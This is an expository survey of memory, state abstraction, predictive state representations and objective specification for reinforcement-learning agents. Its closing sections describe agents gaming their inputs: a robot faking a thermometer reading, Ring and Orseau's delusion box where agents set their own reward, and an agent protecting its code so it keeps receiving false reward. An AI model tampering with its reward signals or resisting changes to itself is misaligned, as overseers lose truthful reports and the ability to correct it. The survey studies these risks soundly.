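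In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculate the least memory an agent needs to reproduce a given expert's behaviour. In one of their tasks, a robot sees which side to grasp an object on and which slot to put it in, then waits before doing either. It needs two bits while it waits, one after the grasp and none after placing the object. If the slot will be shown again in time, the robot doesn't have to remember it.

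The memory a policy needs can be far less than a belief state would hold. In another task, an object has one of up to 512 hidden masses. The mass affects how the robot's arm moves but never what the expert does, so the robot doesn't need to remember it while grasping. With 512 masses, Li and colleagues' trained policies stored only about 0.03 bits at that stage.

An agent with enough memory can still fail to learn to keep the right bits. Li and colleagues trained agents on a task in which they see a few bits, wait, and then answer a question about one of them. The agents learned less reliably as the wait grew, although a longer wait requires no more memory. When they had to remember two or three bits for 100 steps, none of 32 training runs produced an agent that kept them well enough to pass the researchers' test. A suitable policy existed in every case, so the agents could have pursued the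 objective but failed to acquire it.

### How many objectives an agent can act on

A deterministic policy assigns one action to each agent state. If the update rule is fixed and there are $m$ agent states, the number of deterministic policies is therefore

$$|A|^m$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions. In a given environment, every objective that scores these policies makes at least one of them best. If the agent has a fixed way of breaking ties, objectives fall into at most $|A|^m$ classes, and all the objectives in a class lead to the same behaviour.

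Suppose there are two possible observations and two actions. *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026) defines a window of length $k$ as the last $k$ observations and the $k - 1$ actions between them, with shorter windows at the start of a run. This gives:

| Window length | Agent states | Deterministic policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 + 8 = 10 | 1,024 |
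| 3 | 2 + 8 + 32 = 42 | about 4.4 trillion |

There are infinitely many reward functions, so with a window of length 2, at least one of the 1,024 classes must contain infinitely many of them. The number of different behaviours is usually smaller than 1,024, since many policies differ only in how they act on windows that never occur.

The classes depend on the environment. For example, following the cue and opposing it are in the same class in a long corridor but not in a short one. Objectives in the same class can also rank policies other than the best one differently, which matters if training stops early. The bound does not cover policies that choose actions at random, because the action probabilities can take infinitely many values.

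### Policies with no memory

Researchers have studied memoryless policies in particular detail. Their results also apply to policies that act on a window of observations because, as *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) notes, one can treat each window as a single observation.

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, give an example with two states that look the same to the agent. In each state, one action earns $R$ and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action earns $-R$ and leaves the agent where it is. The action that earns $R$ in one state earns $-R$ in the other.

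A memoryless agent that always takes the same action earns $R$ at most once and $-R$ at every step after that. If it chooses its action by a fair coin toss at every step, it earns 0 on average. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate between the two actions, so it loses $R$ at most once and then earns $R$ at every step. With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the best fixed action has a return of −8, the coin toss averages 0, and alternating returns at least 8. An agent that could see the state would get a return of 10.

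Randomising does not always help. In the long corridor, flipping a coin did no better than always turning upward. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, explain that randomising can beat every deterministic policy only if the agent may be in the same agent state more than once in a single run, a result they credit to earlier work by Isbell. If each agent state comes up at most once, the expected payoff is linear in the action probabilities at that state, so some single action does at least as well as any mixture.

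The condition explains why knowing the time can replace randomising. An agent that knows the time never meets the same situation twice. Sinha and Mahajan prove that if a policy may use a different rule at each step, randomising does not help further. They also describe an environment where the correct action follows a fixed schedule that the observations do not reveal. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy that changes with time earns 10, and the best deterministic policy that does not change earns about 4.

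It is less clear how often randomising helps in practice. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* mentions several reports that it does, but also experiments by Cohen and Parmentier (2023) that cast doubt on how general the advantage is.

Hidden state also makes it harder to say which policy is best. In an MDP, a single policy can have the highest possible value from every state. Singh and colleagues show that there may be no such policy when two states look the same to the agent. In their example, action A earns 100 in one of the two states and loses 100 in the other, and action B does the reverse, so any change to the policy that helps in one state hurts in the other. "Maximise the return" then doesn't determine a policy until someone specifies how much each state counts, for example by fixing where the agent starts. Singh and colleagues recommend using the average reward per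 step, which removes the need to weight the states as long as the agent keeps returning to every state.

Finding a good memoryless policy can also be hard. Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best one is NP-hard, according to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, although some standard learning methods often do well anyway. Singh and colleagues found another difficulty with Q-learning, a common algorithm that estimates the value of each action. In an MDP, it converges to the same answer however the agent explores. With hidden state, the agent's behaviour during training affects how often a given observation comes from each state, and therefore what the agent learns.

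### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example shows that decisions can become strange when an agent cannot tell whether it has been in the same situation before. A driver is planning the trip home from a bar. The first motorway exit leads to a dangerous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and passing both leads to a motel (payoff 1). The two exits look the same, and at either one the driver can't remember whether there was an earlier one.

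Always leaving earns 0 and always continuing earns 1, so no deterministic policy gets the driver home. Suppose the driver instead continues with probability $p$ at each exit. The expected payoff is

$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

The expected payoff is highest at $p = 2/3$, where it equals 4/3. With one bit of memory to record passing the first exit, the driver could earn 4.

The difficulty begins when the driver reaches an exit and reconsiders. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two thirds of trips. It therefore seems reasonable to assign a probability of $1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6$ to being at the first. If the driver now chooses a new $p$ for the rest of the trip, the expected payoff is

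$$0.6\,(4p - 3p^2) + 0.4\,(4 - 3p)$$

This is highest at $p = 1/3$, where it equals 1.8, while the original plan gives only 1.6. The driver seems to have a reason to change the plan, even though reaching an exit was certain from the start and the payoffs have not changed.

### Whether to change the plan

Piccione and Rubinstein find only one plan that the driver would never want to revise in this way, which is to continue with probability 4/9. Its expected payoff, calculated at the bar, is about 1.19, less than the 1.33 of the original plan.

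Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. On their view, a driver at one exit decides only what to do there and must take the behaviour at the other exit as given. Suppose the driver expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit. Leaving now is worth

$$0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 4 = 1.6$$

Continuing is worth 2 on average from the first exit and 1 from the second:

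$$0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 1 = 1.6$$

The driver is indifferent and has no reason to abandon the plan. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) states the general result that every strategy optimal at the planning stage is also optimal at the action stage.

In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (1997), Gilboa argues that the problem is set up incorrectly, because a correct model never treats two decisions on the same path as one. Gilboa proposes modelling the driver as two agents, one for each exit, who do not know which of them acts first. If both follow the same rule, they too continue with probability 2/3.

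Piccione and Rubinstein answered their critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997). They point out that Gilboa's two agents could also settle on different rules, with one always leaving and the other always continuing. This would earn 2 on average, which the actual driver cannot achieve. Against Aumann and colleagues, they ask why a driver who changes the rule at one exit should expect to follow the old rule at the other, when the circumstances will seem identical. A driver who assumes that the new rule will apply at later exits returns to 4/9. Piccione and Rubinstein consider both assumptions plausible and do not choose between them.

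Part of the puzzle comes from how the driver averages payoffs. The driver has two occasions to reconsider on a trip that reaches the second exit, but only one on a trip that ends at the first. Averaging over occasions therefore counts the longer trips twice, and these have better payoffs, so the original plan appears to be worth 1.6 at an exit but only 1.33 at the bar.

The revised plan looks worse over a whole trip, because the expected payoff would be only 1 if the driver always continued with probability 1/3. If a system's designer cares about the average result of a complete run, this is a strong reason for the system to stick to the original plan. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) similarly argues that AI agents and teams should judge each action by its effect on the expected payoff calculated before the start.

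Plans can also become unstable when no situation repeats. Suppose the agent in the long corridor plans always to turn up and then sees a cue pointing down. Unlike the driver, it has learned something new, and it would now prefer to turn down at the junction. But by then it will have forgotten the cue and will turn up as planned.

### Whether the driver's wants have changed

Piccione and Rubinstein give the driver the same preferences with or without memory. Home is worth 4, the motel 1 and the dangerous area 0. In this sense, forgetting takes away the driver's means of getting home but not the desire to get there.

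What an observer can learn about those preferences does change, however. Let home be worth $x$ instead of 4. A driver with memory leaves at the second exit whenever $x$ is greater than 1. Without memory, the best probability of continuing is

$$p = \frac{x}{2(x-1)} \text{ if } x > 2, \text{ and } 1 \text{ otherwise}$$

A driver for whom home is worth 1.5 always continues, as does one who would rather sleep at the motel. Once $x$ exceeds 2, an observer can infer how much home is worth from the driver's behaviour, because $p$ falls from 2/3 when $x = 4$ to about 0.51 when $x = 100$. A driver who cannot randomise always continues, whatever home is worth.

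A sign at the second exit can distinguish the two drivers who always continue. The one who values home at 1.5 will turn off there, and the other will drive on. The test works because each driver has preferences about outcomes and can work out a new plan from them.

A simpler agent might have only a table that lists an action for each window. If no window in training contained the cue, the objective does not determine the table's entries for windows that contain it, so giving the agent a longer memory would not reveal a hidden wish to follow the cue. Whether a limited agent has wants it cannot act on therefore depends on how it chooses its actions as well as how much it remembers.

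### When the agent can see the whole state

An agent that observes the environment state needs no memory to pursue a reward far in the future, provided that the reward is Markov. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected return from state $s$. It satisfies

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, a policy that always picks an action with the highest value in the brackets earns the highest possible expected return over an unlimited future, whatever state it starts from. The policy depends only on the current state. Two histories that end in the same state leave the agent with the same prospects, so remembering which one occurred cannot improve its choice.

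The benchmark version of the T-maze can also be run with the cue visible in every cell. A memoryless agent can then walk a corridor of 1,000 cells and turn the correct way every time. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the reward at the end is worth about 0.37 at the start, which is enough to make walking better than standing still. The agent never needs to remember that it is heading for a reward, because it can choose each step from what it sees in its current cell.

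## When a compressed state merges situations the objective separates

Even an agent that can see the whole environment state may be unable to use all of it. A household robot's camera produces millions of pixel values at each step, and the robot rarely sees exactly the same picture twice. Designers and learning algorithms therefore compress the state. A state abstraction is a mapping, $\phi$, that treats several situations as one, for instance by ignoring the colour of a box. Whether this does harm depends on the objective.

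### Standards for a good abstraction

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, brought earlier methods together under five standards. Each standard names what two states must have in common before $\phi$ may merge them. From strictest to loosest, these are:

- **Rewards and transitions.** Every action earns the same reward in both states and has the same probability of leading to each group of merged states.
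- **Values under every policy.** Whatever policy the agent follows afterwards, each action has the same expected return in both states.
- **Optimal values.** Each action has the same expected return in both states if the agent acts optimally afterwards.
- **Best action and its value.** The same action is best in both states, with the same expected return. Other actions may differ.
- **Best action.** The same action is best in both states, but its value may differ.

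Suppose a robot takes a box off a belt and puts it on the left or right shelf, which ends the task. Boxes are red or blue, and a designer proposes leaving the colour out of the state. The effect depends on what the robot is for:

| Objective | Reward for a red box (left, right) | Reward for a blue box (left, right) | Strictest standard that the merger meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the belt | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | Rewards and transitions |
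| Use the left shelf, with half credit for blue on the right | 1, 0 | 1, 0.5 | Best action and its value |
| Use the left shelf, with red worth more | 3, 0 | 1, 0 | Best action |
| Sort by colour | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | None |

Even the strictest standard lets an agent ignore colour when its objective is to clear the belt. If the objective is to sort by colour, the same abstraction removes the information the agent needs. All five standards refer to rewards or to quantities calculated from them, so an abstraction that meets a standard for one objective may not be safe for another.

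A compressed state that preserves the best action in each situation may still not preserve enough for planning. Suppose red boxes are worth 3 on the left shelf and blue boxes 1, and the robot first chooses between a belt of red boxes and a belt of blue ones. Choosing the blue belt also earns an immediate reward of 1, so the red belt is worth 3 and the blue belt 2. Once the colours are merged, both belts lead to the same situation, "holding a box", which can have only one value. The robot then chooses the blue belt because of its immediate reward.

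A policy on the merged state could still choose the red belt and then the left shelf, so the robot can pursue the objective, but ordinary planning fails to find that policy. Walsh, Li and Littman report in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* that planning on the merged states always gives an optimal policy under the four stricter standards but can fail when only the best action is preserved. The same is true of Q-learning. However, if the abstraction preserves only the best action and its value, the learned values may never settle unless the agent's behaviour stays fixed during training, although the resulting policy is optimal either way.

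A compressed state can be much smaller if it has to preserve less. Walsh and colleagues describe a grid world whose state includes a colour and a counter, each with $d$ possible values. Raising the counter always carries a penalty of 1, while the penalty for raising the colour grows with the colour's current value. A compressed state that preserves the optimal value of every action must include the agent's position and the colour, because the colour changes the penalty for an action that is never best. The position is enough to preserve only the best action and its value. With $d = 100$, the number of states for each position falls from 10,000 to 100 and then to 1.

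*Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* adds a qualification to the ordering of the standards.

 

This 2025 paper shows that two states with the same rewards and transitions can have different values under a policy that acts on the detail $\phi$ ignores. This could happen with a robot that handles red and blue boxes differently.

Real abstractions usually meet the standards only approximately. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) bounds the value an agent can lose over an episode of $H$ steps by

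$$H\,\eta_R + \tfrac{1}{2}H^2\,\eta_P$$

where $\eta_R$ and $\eta_P$ measure the errors that merging introduces into rewards and transitions. In a ten-step episode, the reward error has a weight of 10 and the transition error a weight of 50, because a wrong prediction about where the agent will end up affects every later step.

### A state that predicts everything except the reward

A designer might try to avoid the problem by keeping everything needed to predict the environment. A predictive state representation (PSR) does this by describing the present in terms of the probabilities of future observations, without referring to any hidden environment state.

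A test, $q$, is a sequence of future actions and observations, such as "go right and see a door, then go right and see a wall". Its probability, $p(q \mid h)$, is the chance of those observations if the agent takes those actions after history $h$. The probabilities of a limited number of core tests determine those of all other tests. The predictive state, $p(h)$, is the list of core-test probabilities.

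A PSR predicts observations as well as a belief state does, and it is generally easier to learn because it involves only things the agent can observe. But Baisero and Amato (2021) prove in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* that a PSR may be unable to represent the reward.

Their proof uses an environment with many states and actions but only one possible observation. Every test has probability 1 because the agent always receives that observation, so the predictive state is the number 1 after every history. Any function of this number and the next action, linear or not, must therefore give an action the same reward after every history, even though the action's true expected reward may differ between histories.

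For example, suppose a robot without working sensors can flip a heater's switch or wait, and it gets a reward of 1 for waiting while the heater is on. If the robot knows whether the heater was on at the start and remembers its own flips, it can work out whether the heater is on now. The predictive state is the same after one flip as after two, so the robot can't work this out from the predictive state alone.

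Baisero and Amato also give an exact condition for when a linear function of the predictive state can carry the reward. Let $U$ be a matrix with a row for each environment state and a column for each core test, where each entry is the probability of that test from that state. The predictive state is then a compressed version of the belief state:

$$p(h)^\top = b(h)^\top U$$

Let $R$ hold the true rewards, with a row for each state and a column for each action. The predictive state can carry them exactly when some matrix $W$ satisfies

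$$R = UW$$

Each action's reward in a state must be a weighted sum of the core-test probabilities in that state, with the same weights for every state. If such weights $W$ exist, then $b(h)^\top R = b(h)^\top U W = p(h)^\top W$, so the predictive state gives the right expected reward after every history. The condition fails if two states have identical rows in $U$ but different rewards.

The number of core tests, called the rank, never exceeds the number of states. When the two are equal, the condition always holds. The compact PSRs that researchers value for their efficiency are the most likely to fail this condition.

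### The loading corridor

Baisero and Amato give the example of an agent in a corridor of five cells. The agent picks up an item at the left end, carries it to the right end, drops it and returns for another. It can carry only one item at a time and earns a reward of 1 for each pickup and each drop. It can be loaded or unloaded in each cell, so there are 10 states. The agent moves left or right and observes only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between.

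Carrying an item never affects the agent's movement or observations, so every test has the same probability whether or not the agent is loaded. The ten rows of $U$ therefore form five identical pairs, one for each cell, and the rank is 5.

The true rewards differ within two of these pairs. At the left end, an unloaded agent earns 1 and a loaded one earns 0, and at the right end it is the other way round. No $W$ can reproduce this. The closest linear approximation, in the sense of least squares, replaces both numbers with their average:

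| Situation | True reward | Reward on the predictive state |
|---|---|---|
| Left end, unloaded | 1 | 0.5 |
| Left end, loaded | 0 | 0.5 |
| Right end, loaded | 1 | 0.5 |
| Right end, unloaded | 0 | 0.5 |
| Any other cell | 0 | 0 |

Averaging the rewards changes the best behaviour. A full round trip takes eight steps and earns two true rewards, or 0.25 per step. With the averaged rewards, the same trip earns only 0.125 per step, while staying at one end earns 0.5. So an agent that plans with the averaged rewards goes to one end and stays there, although in the real task it earns at most one more reward after arriving.

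In simulation, this agent had an average return of 0.6 on the real task, compared with 4.5 for an optimal agent and 1.2 for one that moved at random. When Baisero and Amato scored the same behaviour with the averaged rewards, staying at one end had a return of 9.1 and shuttling had 2.6.

An agent can shuttle between the two ends with one bit of memory that records which end it visited last. The history contains this bit, but the predictive state omits it because no future observation depends on it.

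### How often the condition fails

Baisero and Amato checked 63 test problems, 60 of them from a well-known public collection, and found that 8 failed the condition. In each of those 8, the largest error in the approximated reward was at least half the largest true reward.

They could compute policies for six of the eight. The table gives average returns on the true task over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps:

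| Problem | Random policy | Policy from PSR rewards | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| heaven/hell | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| line4-2goals | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| load/unload | 1.2 | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| paint | −4.2 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| parr | 4.3 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| stand-tiger | −122.3 | 0.0 | 49.2 |

The policy from PSR rewards did worse than the optimal policy in five problems. In the sixth, line4-2goals, even random behaviour matched the optimal policy. The loss was below a tenth in "parr", but in the corridor the policy did worse than chance. Most of the 63 problems are small textbook cases, so the condition's failure in 8 of them is weak evidence of how often it would fail in practical systems.

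One remedy is to let the agent observe its rewards and include them in the tests. But rewards may be unavailable after training, as Vamplew and Foale also pointed out, and an agent that sees them could use them to infer the hidden state. Baisero and Amato instead add expected future rewards to the predictions that make up the state. Two histories then share a state only if they give the same predictions for future rewards as well as future observations. Policies computed on this enlarged state matched the optimal returns in all six problems, within sampling error.

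### What an agent learns from merged situations

If merged situations have different rewards, somebody or something must settle what the merged situation is worth. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, define its reward as a weighted average:

$$r_\phi(x, a) = \sum_{s:\,\phi(s) = x} w(s)\, r(s, a)$$

Here $x$ is the merged situation, and the weights $w(s)$ of its states add up to 1. The definition doesn't specify the weights, so the same abstraction can give many different problems.

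Their example also shows how merging states can make a Markov reward depend on history. An agent takes action $a$ or $b$, each of which leads to a different state, and $\phi$ merges those two states. Taking $a$ next earns 0 if the previous action was $a$ and 1 if it was $b$, so the merged state and current action don't determine the reward.

In reinforcement learning, the training data supply the weights. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025), in *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs*, study an agent that learns values for its agent states, $z$, while following a fixed behaviour, $\mu$. They prove that the values converge to those of an MDP with the reward

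$$r_\mu(z, a) = \sum_s \zeta_\mu(s \mid z)\, r(s, a)$$

where $\zeta_\mu(s \mid z)$ is how often, in the long run, the environment is in state $s$ when the agent state is $z$. The transition probabilities are averages of the same kind. The result requires the agent to keep trying every action in every agent state.

The robot from earlier should sort boxes by colour but cannot see colour. If a fraction $p$ of the boxes are red, putting a box on the left shelf earns $p$ on average and putting it on the right earns $1 - p$. The robot therefore learns to put everything on the left in a warehouse where 70% of boxes are red, and everything on the right in one where 30% are red, even though the designer wrote the same reward for both. If someone moved the robot trained in the first warehouse to the second, it would put 70% of the boxes on the wrong shelf.

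As with hidden states, the weights can depend on how the agent behaves during training. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Reinforcement Learning with Soft State Aggregation*, proved an early version of the convergence result, which holds even when that behaviour depends on details the learned values ignore.

In the loading corridor, for instance, the average reward at an end cell could take very different values:

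- If the data come from an agent that shuttles perfectly, the average is 1, because the agent always arrives ready to load or unload and leaves at once.
- If the agent moves left or right at random, the average is 1/8. A round trip takes 40 steps on average, of which the agent spends 8 at the left end, and only one of those 8 earns a reward.
- If the agent stays at one end, the average there approaches 0.

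None of these equals the 0.5 that Baisero and Amato's method gives. Their approximation weights all states equally, regardless of how often each one occurs. They explain that weighting likely histories more heavily should reduce the error, but that designers seldom know in advance which histories are likely.

The choice of weights matters more in some tasks than in others. In the corridor, staying at an end is the best plan on the merged state for any equal, positive reward at the two ends. An agent that kept learning from its own experience there would see the reward fall towards 0. For the sorting robot, the weights determine the plan. Equal weights would make the two shelves equally good, while weights from real data would favour the shelf for the more common colour.

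### Representations that agents learn for themselves

Many current agents learn their own compressed state as part of a world model, which predicts how the environment will respond to the agent's actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) warns that such a state may keep features that are easy to predict and discard information that matters for control.

Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, tested how the training target affects what a model's state contains. The experiment used images generated from four slowly changing variables and a much more conspicuous distractor. A simple readout from the images could recover most of the variation in the four variables ($R^2$ of about 0.85, where 1 would be perfect). A readout from the model's state scored only 0.10 after training with a single number as the target, and 0.765 when the target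 covered all four variables. When the target had one, two, three or four independent parts, the state contained exactly that many variables.

A state trained for one objective may therefore lack information needed for another. But a model that learns to reproduce its observations may capture the relevant variables anyway. Vakalis found that a single reward was enough in such cases.

Training a model only to predict can also leave information out of its state. In a separate environment, Vakalis trained a model to predict the next item in a sequence. One hidden quantity could be inferred only from many steps of data, and tracking it would have improved the training score by about 0.3%. The model did not store it in any form the tests could detect. When Vakalis also trained the model to output the quantity directly, it learned the quantity from the same data. A PSR leaves out facts that have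 no effect on future observations, but this model left out one that had a small effect. Vakalis describes this part of the work as exploratory.

Good performance is weak evidence that a learned state is accurate. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) examined three world models on continuous control tasks and found that high reward did not imply an accurate model of how the environment changes, particularly when the models learned from images.

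Language model agents offer a more readable example. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) replaced an agent's full history with a short state that a program updates at each step. The agent's own language model wrote and revised the programs, and the researchers kept those that shortened the agent's input without reducing its success rate in training by more than a tenth. They searched separately for programs for each of ten types of household and science task.

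The savings varied widely by task. When the task was to pick up an object and put it somewhere, the best program cut the agent's input by 71%, and the agent succeeded on 96% of new tasks, compared with 100% using the full history. For tasks with two objects, the input fell by only 7%, and in one type of physics task it grew by 5%. Chittepu and colleagues found no systematic difference in success when they averaged the results over all ten task types and three runs.

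The programs also tracked different facts. The one for moving an object tracked the agent's location, the places it had searched, the target's location, what the agent was holding and the stage of the task. Programs for other household tasks tracked whether an object was clean, hot or cool. An agent using the first program would presumably struggle with a request to heat something, because its state has no obvious place to record that the object has been heated. The selection rule is based only on task success and input length, so it gives no reason to keep a fact that matters to the user but doesn't affect whether the task counts as a success.

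### Giving an agent a new reward after training

Some researchers try to prepare an agent for many rewards at once, an approach called zero-shot reinforcement learning. The agent first learns about its environment without a particular task. A user then supplies a reward, and the agent immediately produces a policy for it. In the forward-backward method, the agent learns a short list of features, $B(s)$, for each state, and converts a new reward into an equally short list of numbers. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the conversion as

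$$z_r = E_{s \sim \rho}\big[B(s)\, r(s)\big]$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of states in the training data. The policy depends on the reward only through $z_r$, so two rewards with the same $z_r$ produce the same behaviour. If two states have identical features, only the sum of their rewards, weighted by how common each state is, affects the result. This is the averaging of the sorting robot again, except that it now happens when the user states the objective.

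Both *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) describe a guarantee that the policy is optimal for any reward that is a weighted sum of the learned features, a condition with the same form as $R = UW$. The forward-backward method can in theory represent any reward, because it learns its features instead of starting from a fixed set, but in practice the rewards it can represent depend on the number of features and on how much of the environment the training data cover.

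### When the agent's picture of the world changes

An agent can also keep its goal but replace its model of the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects. Its utility function still assigns values to states of the old model, but the agent now reasons about states of the new one. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's model of the world's possible states.

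Defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings would avoid the crisis, since those stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world itself. A reward signal is only a proxy for what they want, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

De Blanc instead proposes translating the goal, a utility function $U$ on the states of the old model $O_0$, into the new model $O_1$. The procedure looks for a mapping $\phi$ that gives each new state a probability distribution over old states. The value of a new state is then the expected value of $U$ under that distribution.

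To find $\phi$, the procedure also looks for a mapping in the opposite direction, $\phi^{-1}$, which need not be an exact inverse. The two mappings should let each model stand in for the other. Suppose we translate a new state into old terms, predict the effect of an action with the old model, and translate the result back. The answer should be close to the new model's own prediction:

$$\phi^{-1}\, T_0^a\, \phi \approx T_1^a$$

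where $T_0^a$ and $T_1^a$ hold the two models' transition probabilities for action $a$. The same should hold in the other direction, and the models should agree about sensor readings after translation. A computer search then adjusts both mappings to make the total mismatch as small as possible.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can sense whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best mapping from ten runs matched the ends with the ends and split the new middle cell almost equally between the two old middle cells. As hoped, the translated goal gave the right end a value of 1 and every other cell 0.

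The result is less clear for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, the same mapping would give the new second cell a value of 1 and the new middle cell a value of about 0.5. The old goal contained no distinction that would determine whether the middle cell should count.

De Blanc acknowledges that the method is ad hoc, works only for models with a finite number of states, and takes too much computation for large ones. The search can also stop at a mapping that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, as it did in some runs on the corridor.

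Another weakness is that the mismatch score ignores the utility function. Suppose an agent wants a coin in a sealed box to show heads, but the coin never moves and nothing the agent senses depends on it. Even if the new model is identical to the old one, two mappings fit perfectly. One matches heads with heads, and the other matches heads with tails, which reverses the goal. A search from a random starting point is equally likely to find either. Keeping the original labels would rule out the reversed mapping, but de Blanc requires the mapping to depend only on the models' structure, not on their states' labels.

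## Objectives about things the agent cannot observe

De Blanc's agent could have avoided its crisis by caring only about its sensor readings, but its designers cared about the world itself. An agent learns about the world only through its inputs, so it is not obvious that it can care about the world too. That depends on what its utility is a function of.

### Three ways to define the utility

Suppose a robot looks after a freezer full of vaccine and sees only a thermometer reading. Its designer could define its utility in three ways:

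- **Over observations.** The robot gets 1 when the thermometer reads "cold" and 0 otherwise.
- **Over a hidden variable in its model.** The robot gets 1 when the vaccine is cold. It never observes this directly, so it uses the expected value according to its model of the freezer.
- **Over its belief state.** The utility is some function of $b$, the probability the robot gives to the vaccine being cold.

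The compressor fails, and the vaccine and thermometer both warm up. The robot can call for a repair, which works 90% of the time and subtracts 0.1 from its utility, or hold an ice pack against the thermometer, which subtracts 0.01. If its utility depends on its observations, the ice pack has an expected utility of 0.99 and the repair 0.8. If its utility depends on the vaccine's temperature, the repair still has an expected utility of 0.8, but the ice pack has −0.01.

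A utility over beliefs can lead to the same choice as a utility over the vaccine. If the utility is simply $b$, the robot calls for the repair. The ice pack doesn't help, because the robot knows why the reading has changed. In general, the belief it expects to have after an action equals its current estimate of what will be true:

$$E\big[b_{t+1}(s) \mid h_t, a\big] = P(s_{t+1} = s \mid h_t, a)$$

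An action that changes only the reading does not change the right side, so it cannot raise $b$ on average. This assumes that the robot's model includes the ice pack's effect and that the robot uses the same model to work out its future beliefs.

Other functions of $b$ produce different behaviour. Suppose the robot gets 1 only if $b$ is at least 0.95, and $b$ is now 0.9. Opening the door would show whether the vaccine is cold, but the warm air would lower the chance that the vaccine is cold to 0.8. A robot whose utility is $b$ keeps the door shut. The robot with the threshold opens it, because $b$ then has an 80% chance of reaching the threshold instead of no chance. This robot wants to be sure that the vaccine is cold, even if finding out puts the vaccine at risk.

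### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what agents would do if they could control their own inputs. They imagined a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program $d_t$ for the box, which converts the environment's output $o^e_t$ into the agent's observation:

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

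They compared four idealised agents that plan perfectly and would need unlimited computing power:

| Agent | What gives it utility | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A reward signal that is part of its observation | Yes, to set the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy a goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to produce those observations at once |
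| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Not consistently, because the box blocks new information |

The case of the reinforcement-learning agent shows how the reasoning works. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let $P$ be the probability the agent gives to a working box, and let $\bar r$ be its average reward without using one. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1 - P)$, even if we assume that the agent gets full reward whenever there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once

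$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

An agent that earns 0.5 on average without the box must be about 67% sure that the box works before it switches to using it, and one that earns 0.9 must be about 91% sure. Doing well at the real task delays the switch but does not prevent it, because the agent can explore until it is sure enough.

Ring and Orseau argue for these claims but do not fully prove them. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent assumes that it already knows the true environment, and they expect an agent that has to learn the environment to behave similarly.

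An agent that uses the box may still have reason to act. Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simple case where the only alternative program gets no reward, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent that wants only to survive. It has no interest in the task, but it must protect itself to keep receiving the false reward.

### Hibbard's model-based utility

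Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed defining utility over a model's hidden variables. The agent first learns a model $q$ from its history, preferring short models that explain the history well. It then calculates its utility from the model's possible internal histories, $z$, weighted by their probabilities:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

Hibbard's main example has an environment with three binary variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$. At each step, $r$ takes the previous value of $s$, and $v$ takes the previous value of $r$. The new $s$ is 1 if the previous $r$ and $v$ differed and 0 if they matched, except that 1% of the time this value is flipped.

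The agent observes $s$ and $v$, but it can replace both with values of its choice, which gives it a simple delusion box. It also guesses a value at each step and gets a utility of 1 if the guess equals "the environment variable that is not observed".

During a training period, the agent sees $s$ and $v$ repeat a pattern of seven steps. Two binary variables have only four combinations, so they cannot keep track of a seven-step pattern. The pattern also usually continues from the right place after the agent has used the box, so the environment must be storing that place somewhere other than $s$ and $v$. The shortest model that explains these observations has a third variable, $r$, and the description in the utility function refers to it.

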